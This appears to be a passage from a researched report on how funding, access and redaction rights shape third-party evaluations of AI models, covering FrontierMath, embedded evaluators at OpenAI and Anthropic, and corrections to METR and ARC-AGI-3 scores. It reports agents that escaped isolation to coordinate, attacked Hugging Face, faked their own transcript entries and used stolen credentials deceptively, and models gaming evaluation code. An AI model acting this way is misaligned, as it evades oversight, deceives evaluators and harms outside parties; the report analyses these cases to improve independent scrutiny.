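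| Donors with shares in a developer | Tallinn and SaferAI, as reported | Lenient towards that developer | Generous towards that developer |
| Investors in the evaluator | Vals AI | Depends on who its main customers are | Depends on who its main customers are |
| Companies choosing an AI model | A bank or law firm | Little, or slightly strict | Little |
| Governments | UK AISI and CAISI | Lenient towards domestic industry, or cautious where officials fear blame | Harsh towards a rival country's models |

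The predictions for donors and governments allow for bias in either direction, so almost any unexpected result could be explained afterwards. The prediction for evaluators paid by developers is more specific about safety ratings and would be easier to prove wrong.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute about a payer in AI evaluation was over what the payer could see, and involved no score known to be false. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. The best models solved under 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned.

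The funding attracted wide attention only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied there that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors.

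Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise. Even without training on the problems, a developer might learn from them which kinds of mathematics to work on. OpenAI's competitors had no such access.

Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a hold-out set of about 50 problems and would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. When Epoch later added a harder tier of 50 problems, it held out 20 of them.

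A hold-out set of that size can expose a large unfair advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems whose solutions its developer has seen. If that score reflects its real ability, it should solve 12 or 13 of 50 equally hard problems in the hold-out. It would solve five or fewer only about 0.7% of the time, so a score that low would be good evidence that the original result was inflated. The set would be much worse at detecting a small advantage, such as one that raised a score from 22% to 25%.

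In April 2025, Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 and measured about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had used more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. It still showed why readers needed a score that the sponsor hadn't produced.

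In this case the payer obtained ownership, early knowledge and a period of secrecy, none of which required Epoch's staff to soften anything. Bansal and Maini suggest that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing possible conflicts. If the first version of FrontierMath had included one, readers could have interpreted o3's score properly from the start, and mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute on those terms.

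### Free computing, office space and tools

Developers can support evaluators without paying them, and not only by letting them use models for free. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to give METR staff hardware, office space and access to internal tools. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the tools and computing power it needs for independent tests, according to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo plans to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

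Some of this support is hard to avoid. An evaluator can't examine an unreleased model on its own computers unless the developer hands over a copy, and developers have strong security reasons to refuse. Free computing is also less tempting than cash, since an evaluator can't use it to pay salaries.

Free computing from a developer affects an evaluator's incentives if the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for it. Suppose an evaluator needs $3 million of computing for a year's tests and a developer supplies it free. If the evaluator would have raised that money and run the tests anyway, losing the developer's support would cost it $3 million, just as losing a grant of that size would. If it would never have run the tests without the support, it would lose the research and the prestige, which may be worth more or less than $3 million.

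The amount of free compute a developer gives an evaluator can also affect the result, even if nobody asks for leniency, because an evaluator with too little compute can't fully elicit the model's capabilities. Agreeing on a fixed allowance before testing begins would prevent the developer from cutting the supply when results become awkward. Publishing the allowance would show readers how thoroughly the evaluator could test the model.

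### Shares, takeovers and job moves

An evaluator's owners can also tie it to a developer. The clearest evidence again comes from credit rating. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied the decade after Moody's became a public company, when Berkshire Hathaway and the investment firm Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference was greater when the investment was larger or had been held for longer. The researchers conclude that neither the issuers' characteristics nor better information at Moody's can explain the difference.

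The issuers in that study shared an owner with Moody's, which is a looser tie than a direct payment. The result should therefore concern any AI evaluator whose investors also hold shares in the developers it tests.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has had ties to two competing developers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while trying to understand a series of security breaches that OpenAI's models had caused. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising that report, adds that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5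 billion, over four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion. The companies did not agree on an acquisition.

In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

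A possible takeover can create a much larger incentive than a fee. The reported price was at least $3.75 billion above Goodfire's last valuation. If a harsh report reduced the chance of such an offer by one percentage point, and Goodfire's owners would have accepted it, the report would cost them $37.5 million on average. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed that the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, which gives the managers some reason to protect its credibility with all of those developers. Anthropic's $1 million stake is small by comparison and, if anything, would encourage Goodfire to be harsher on OpenAI.

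People also move between evaluators and developers. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to be lenient, but the effect after they move is less obvious. A 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning listed Tomek Korbak at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, and both later worked at OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed them in 2026. They told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, they were still interested in outside scrutiny after joining OpenAI.

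Evaluators' personal ties to AI companies can matter even when nobody changes jobs. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that doesn't rule out bias from personal ties, because friends and former colleagues may still influence its judgement. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified to test a frontier model will know people who build one. It is therefore more practical to disclose close ties and keep people who have them away from the relevant evaluation than to look for evaluators who have none.

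### Paid and unpaid ratings of the same AI model

No published study has compared ratings of the same AI model by paid and unpaid evaluators. The mapping of 519 evaluations traced who funded the tests but did not measure whether funding changed the results. In Bansal and Maini's experiment, AI models played the rival companies, and neither received a fee.

Existing reports wouldn't allow a good comparison because evaluators seldom ask the same question. In OpenAI's new programme, Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, while METR will examine a large training run and OpenAI's monitoring. If Apollo's report were more reassuring than METR's, the difference could be due to subject, access, methods or funding.

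Anthropic's arrangements come closer to what such a study needs. Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR plans to use its own funds for similar work at Anthropic. If both gave a probability for the same failure in the same model, readers could see whether the paid evaluator was consistently more favourable. However, Anthropic chose both evaluators, and they also differ in skill and commercial interests, so a consistent gap would be weaker evidence than the S&P comparison, in which the same agency rated bonds before and after it changed who paid.

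## What developers control through access and publication rights

An evaluator that refuses all payment still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The developer chooses which evaluator to invite, when the work starts and which records the evaluator sees. It often has a contractual right to approve the report or remove parts of it, and it later decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

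Control over access can influence a report even if the developer never threatens the evaluator. Suppose the next invitation is worth $10 million to an evaluator in research, prestige and donations, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that invitation from 90% to 70%. Softening the report is then worth $2 million to the evaluator, as much as the fee in the earlier example, but there is no payment to discover.

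Evaluators used to have even fewer rights. METR's early non-disclosure agreements covered all its work on GPT-4 and Claude, and METR asked people in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* not to call that work an audit. By 2026 METR was publishing long reports on what happens inside developers, and the debate had shifted to what those reports could contain.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Both companies were preparing to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. In October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said that, as of October 5, the companies still wanted strict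 editorial control. By October 8, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

The companies feared that an evaluator's staff could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was for the developer's employees to watch embedded teams work. Another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

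Much of the story holds up despite these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it depends on what counts as confidential. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, and if the developer can remove any of it, the evaluator effectively needs approval for each sentence. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

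The right to disclose redactions is still valuable. Suppose 20 of 100 reports contain a serious finding, and developers remove it from 10 of them because it would reveal a secret. Suppose they also remove important but harmless material from 8 of the other 80. If readers aren't told about redactions, 90 reports look clean, and 10 of those (11%) hide a serious finding. If evaluators mark every important redaction, 72 reports look clean and none of them hides a serious finding, while 10 of the 18 marked reports (56%) do. Readers of a marked report then know that a serious finding may be missing, though not what it is.

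### Three tiers of access at Anthropic

A few days after its first story, Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None |
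| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the third tier, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Readers would then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence, but a public objection would embarrass Anthropic, which should discourage careless redactions.

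SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but an evaluator in the first tier needs approval for the report that may determine whether it moves up, so it has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel. A reassuring report from the first tier is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from the third, and readers need to know which tier it came from.

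### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 and assigned each a separate subject. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, each assessor gets "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

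Apollo will examine four claims about covert subversion by models: training didn't reward it, demanding tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, so outsiders will probably learn less from its work than from Apollo's, which is due to produce two public reports.

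Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

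Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are missing or out of reach, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn only that OpenAI wouldn't attest to something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, which an outsider could easily take for fact. But it also makes a whistleblower's account hardest to publish when no other evidence exists, and asking OpenAI to attest could reveal who talked. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

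Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to invite them voluntarily. But he complains that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12, when he pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of retreat. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase, so it may still expand access.

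The complaint matters because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow up on anything it finds. If METR finds a worrying pattern in the run OpenAI selected, it has no agreed right to check whether the same pattern appears in other runs. OpenAI did pick its largest run, which is a sensible place to look for problems.

### What OpenAI changed in the Hugging Face report

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring system worked. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the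 rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate. Their 91-page analysis appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' dealings with OpenAI in unusual detail.

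OpenAI set the period the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the exercise itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. Yet agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before the period began, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after it ended. A report's scope can exclude the questions most awkward for the developer even when every sentence in the report is accurate.

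The depth of access had a large, measurable effect. The investigators worked with about 80 agent transcripts on their first visit, and OpenAI later added around 200. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators asked for a more complete set but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first accepted that offer, saying a complete set would take much longer to assemble.

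On the second visit, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With the larger collection, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and believed they had identified the agent behind six more.

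The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. They found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all in small-scale tests. They would have missed this if they had published after their first visit, which lasted two days. Being free to tell readers how incomplete the evidence was probably helped them get the extra records, since they would otherwise have published a report on OpenAI and disclosed that it was based on about 30% of the activity.

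OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI removed details of how the research model was trained and used, some quantities, and part of one agent's name. It also sent several rounds of comments, and the investigators responded by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

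The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes, and that they stand by those conclusions. The drafts changed a great deal, but according to the published timeline, the main changes came from new data. Because the drafts are private, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's comments softened the report. A change of emphasis can affect how serious the conclusions seem to readers without altering any of them.

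The best evidence of pressure is a footnote in which the investigators wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting. They describe no threat from OpenAI. They were trying to protect future investigations, possibly by other people, so the pressure came partly from their own belief that such work is valuable.

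*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* contains plenty that OpenAI would presumably have preferred not to publicise, including agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. A commenter on the forum copy praised the investigators but goes too far in saying that nobody should call the report independent, given OpenAI's editorial control and the investigators' reliance on its goodwill. The criticism of the report's narrow scope is harder to answer. METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and neither happened here.

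### What Anthropic's redactions left out

In its November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its overall conclusions about risk but couldn't show much of the evidence for them. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on redacted information.

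In a statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

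Readers did get the main estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a doubling, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

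The redactions did more harm to the forecast. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers would need that evidence to judge the conclusion for themselves.

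The missing evidence might not have made Anthropic look worse. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Some of it might have led outsiders to a smaller estimate than METR's, so the redactions protect METR from criticism as well as keeping Anthropic's secrets.

Redactions weaken an evaluator's reputational incentive to stay honest, even when the developer leaves its conclusions alone. The evaluator in the earlier example could gain $2 million by softening a finding but had a $45 million reputation to lose. If readers who saw the evidence had a 6% chance of catching the change, the expected loss would be $2.7 million, and the evaluator would do better to stay honest. If redactions halved that chance, the expected loss would fall to $1.35 million, less than the gain from softening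 the finding.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as admitting that "we redacted a lot." He said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He defended the redactions on the grounds that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have harmed Anthropic commercially and worsened the risks METR worries about by helping other developers go faster.

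### Dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on developers' employees who know where to look. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

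Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired all broke its rules on sensitive information, and said its internal investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in an open letter. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

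The public record doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if someone shared material that he thought his job allowed him to share and OpenAI thought it didn't. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the material was, citing the privacy of employment matters, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was.

Evaluators may suffer in either case. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably say less to the next team. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it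 hasn't, and it signed its agreement with METR the following month.

### Finished models and training runs

Developers also decide at what stage outsiders see a model. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a deceptive model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Training records can provide further evidence, such as whether a model earned rewards by deceiving its graders or whether an early checkpoint misbehaved more openly than later ones.

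In *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, Apollo Research proposes that an outsider review these records and publish only the conclusion, so that a developer can support its claims without revealing secrets. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can, but argues that noticing how scheming develops takes different skills from building models, and that one evaluator could pool those skills across several developers. It says this would work only if such assessments became the norm, since a single cooperative developer couldn't support the necessary expertise. Apollo would presumably be paid for some of this work, so it has a financial interest in the proposal.

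The Hugging Face incident supports the argument. Agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards in training for about two months before the attack. OpenAI also said that the research model behind most of the attack was never meant to become a product, so tests limited to models awaiting release would not have covered it. METR's work at Anthropic is a milder example. Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration was 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

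Early testing can also raise false alarms, because a half-trained model may show faults that later training removes. It could also expose training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A compromise is to test after important changes. UK AISI suggests testing when a model outperforms the previous best during training, when a developer adds significant features after release, and when outside advances let users get more out of an existing model.

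### The case for trade secrets

Critics sometimes underrate developers' case for secrecy. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic and later inside OpenAI could unintentionally carry valuable methods from one to the other. McCandlish's argument about safety is also plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every developer, including careless ones. Evaluators keep secrets for similar reasons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may need to hide its test questions from the developer to keep the test valid.

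The information a developer most wants to protect is often the information that matters most for judging risk. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and harder to monitor, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method. The developer decides what counts as secret, and outsiders can't tell whether it also wanted to avoid embarrassment.

These arguments justify keeping some evidence from the public. They give developers much less reason to withhold it from an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement. They give developers almost no reason to control the evaluator's conclusions, since a statement such as "We believe the monitoring is inadequate" contains very little that a competitor could copy.

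Developers can also make evaluators more dependent when they protect secrets by barring them from working for competitors at the same time. An evaluator that used to divide its work equally among four developers may have to rely on one. If it then lost that developer's goodwill, it would lose all of its current access instead of a quarter. The rule would also prevent Apollo from applying its expertise at several developers at once.

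### Better informed or more sympathetic

Working inside a company makes evaluators better informed. The Hugging Face investigators saw far more after their third visit than after their first. METR also questioned what people inside Anthropic told it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and estimated a company-wide acceleration of about twofold. In May, after seeing non-public material, METR had also published its view that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

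Evaluators with inside access get much of their information through the developer. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's non-public evidence came from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. All three can be accurate and still reflect how the company sees itself. An evaluator who hears the reasons for a decision from the people who made it may understand the decision better but also judge it more kindly.

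The software an evaluator uses can also bias its report in favor of the agents under review. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They had so little time that they relied on Sol to read transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's review didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. The investigators worried that their report might be too charitable to the agents as a result.

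The evidence so far suggests that access makes evaluators better informed and somewhat more sympathetic. It is easier to measure how much more they learn, because METR published how much of the activity it could see at each stage. The evidence of increased sympathy comes mainly from the investigators' own account of their editing, so the size of the effect is unknown. But it needn't affect everyone in an organisation. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the Anthropic investigation as her colleagues' work, read their report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

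## In which direction published ratings have erred

If access to models makes evaluators sympathetic to developers and fear of blame makes them nervous, their published errors should lean one way or the other. But such a pattern is evidence of bias only if it matches the evaluator's incentives. A faulty scoring rule can also overrate every model, including models from companies the evaluator has no reason to please.

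One way to write this down is

error = a + b × stake + noise.

The error in a rating is the published rating minus the rating that the evidence supports. A fault in the method produces the same error for every model, while bias from incentives produces an error that varies with how much the evaluator would gain from a higher rating. For example, an evaluator might rate ten models, five of them from developers that give it early access. If it overstates all ten ratings by 6 points, the method is probably at fault. If it overstates the ratings of those developers' models by 10 points and the others by 2, the average error is still 6, but the 8-point gap matches its interests.

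The bond study by Jiang and colleagues came close to this standard because it found that S&P's ratings rose only where S&P or the issuer had more to gain. No AI evaluator has corrected enough ratings for a similar comparison. But the record shows which way individual corrections and choices moved a score, and who would have liked the result.

### Corrections to capability scores

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol put a time horizon of 11.3 hours first, ahead of the 71 hours and more than 270 hours it got by treating the model's cheating differently. METR got the first figure by applying its usual rule, not by choosing among the results afterwards. The rule counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and it left Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The same rule gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4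 a horizon of 5.7 hours instead of 13, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news summary.

An evaluator that fixes its rule in advance can't easily adjust it to suit one developer, but it can still choose a rule that shifts every score in the same direction. This rule gives the lowest of the three figures. OpenAI's marketing staff would presumably have preferred 270 hours, though anyone there who wanted Sol to look manageable would have preferred 11.3.

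METR's revision of March 2026 also moved scores down. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on about 230 tasks of different lengths. On a task that takes a skilled person t hours, the curve gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had been penalising large values of β by mistake, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, METR (2026) reported.

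A shallow curve inflates a strong model's horizon because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail. If a model completes 70% of three-hour tasks, a β of 1 puts its horizon at 7 hours, while a β of 0.6 puts it at about 12. Careless failures on easy tasks also inflate the horizon, because the curve flattens to fit them. As an experiment, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

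METR then tried other defensible choices, and most of them also lowered the newest models' 50% horizons. Using different curve shapes lowered them by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, although Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When lengths are rough estimates, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, which may have further inflated the best models' horizons.

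METR's headline figures for the strongest models have therefore probably been too high. Errors in that direction would suit donors who worry about fast progress, as well as developers' marketing. But the same faults made METR's 80% horizons too low, which an evaluator trying to make AI look powerful would hardly want. METR also disclosed the mistake and published the list of other choices that would lower its best-known figures. In January, METR (2026) had already published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision. The errors look much more like the result of faulty methods than of a wish to please anyone.

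Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed the low score to ARC Prize's test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with summaries, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding, but it uses the same settings in its products, and engineers at other developers could repeat the test.

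Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% first, from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and then 99.9% from a harness with the features OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI's launch page quoted only the 99.9%, mentioned the harness only in a footnote, and compared the figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the unfair one.

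After a developer complained, ARC Prize published a figure that the developer wanted. But ARC Prize also had a reason to keep the harder harness, because a benchmark is worth more to its owner while models can't solve it. ARC Prize also reported that Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of levels, although it had expected people to stay ahead on that measure. According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Favouritism is harder to suspect because OpenAI's models are not the only ones that gain from a better harness.

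Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath also raised scores. On May 11, 2026, Epoch warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June 12 the share was 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

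Errors in the old answer key seem to have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If each of those 19 errors turned a right answer into a wrong one, a perfect model would have scored 62%. OpenAI now advertises 98% for Astra in its opening paragraph and 97.6% in its table. The latter corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

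OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but the benchmark's errors lowered OpenAI's scores, which is the opposite of what an evaluator biased toward its sponsor would produce. The errors also lowered its rivals' scores, as a faulty answer key would regardless of who funded the benchmark. If the errors had reflected bias, correcting them would have changed OpenAI's scores by a different amount than its rivals' scores. The rankings stayed stable, which suggests that any such difference was small.

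| Rating | Choice or correction | Effect on the score | Who argued for it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as failure | Lowest of three figures | METR |
| METR on recent models | Remove a fitting penalty | Down by up to 20% | METR |
| ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra | Add a second harness | From 62.7% to 99.9% | OpenAI |
| Epoch AI on FrontierMath | Fix or remove faulty problems | Up for models generally | Epoch AI |

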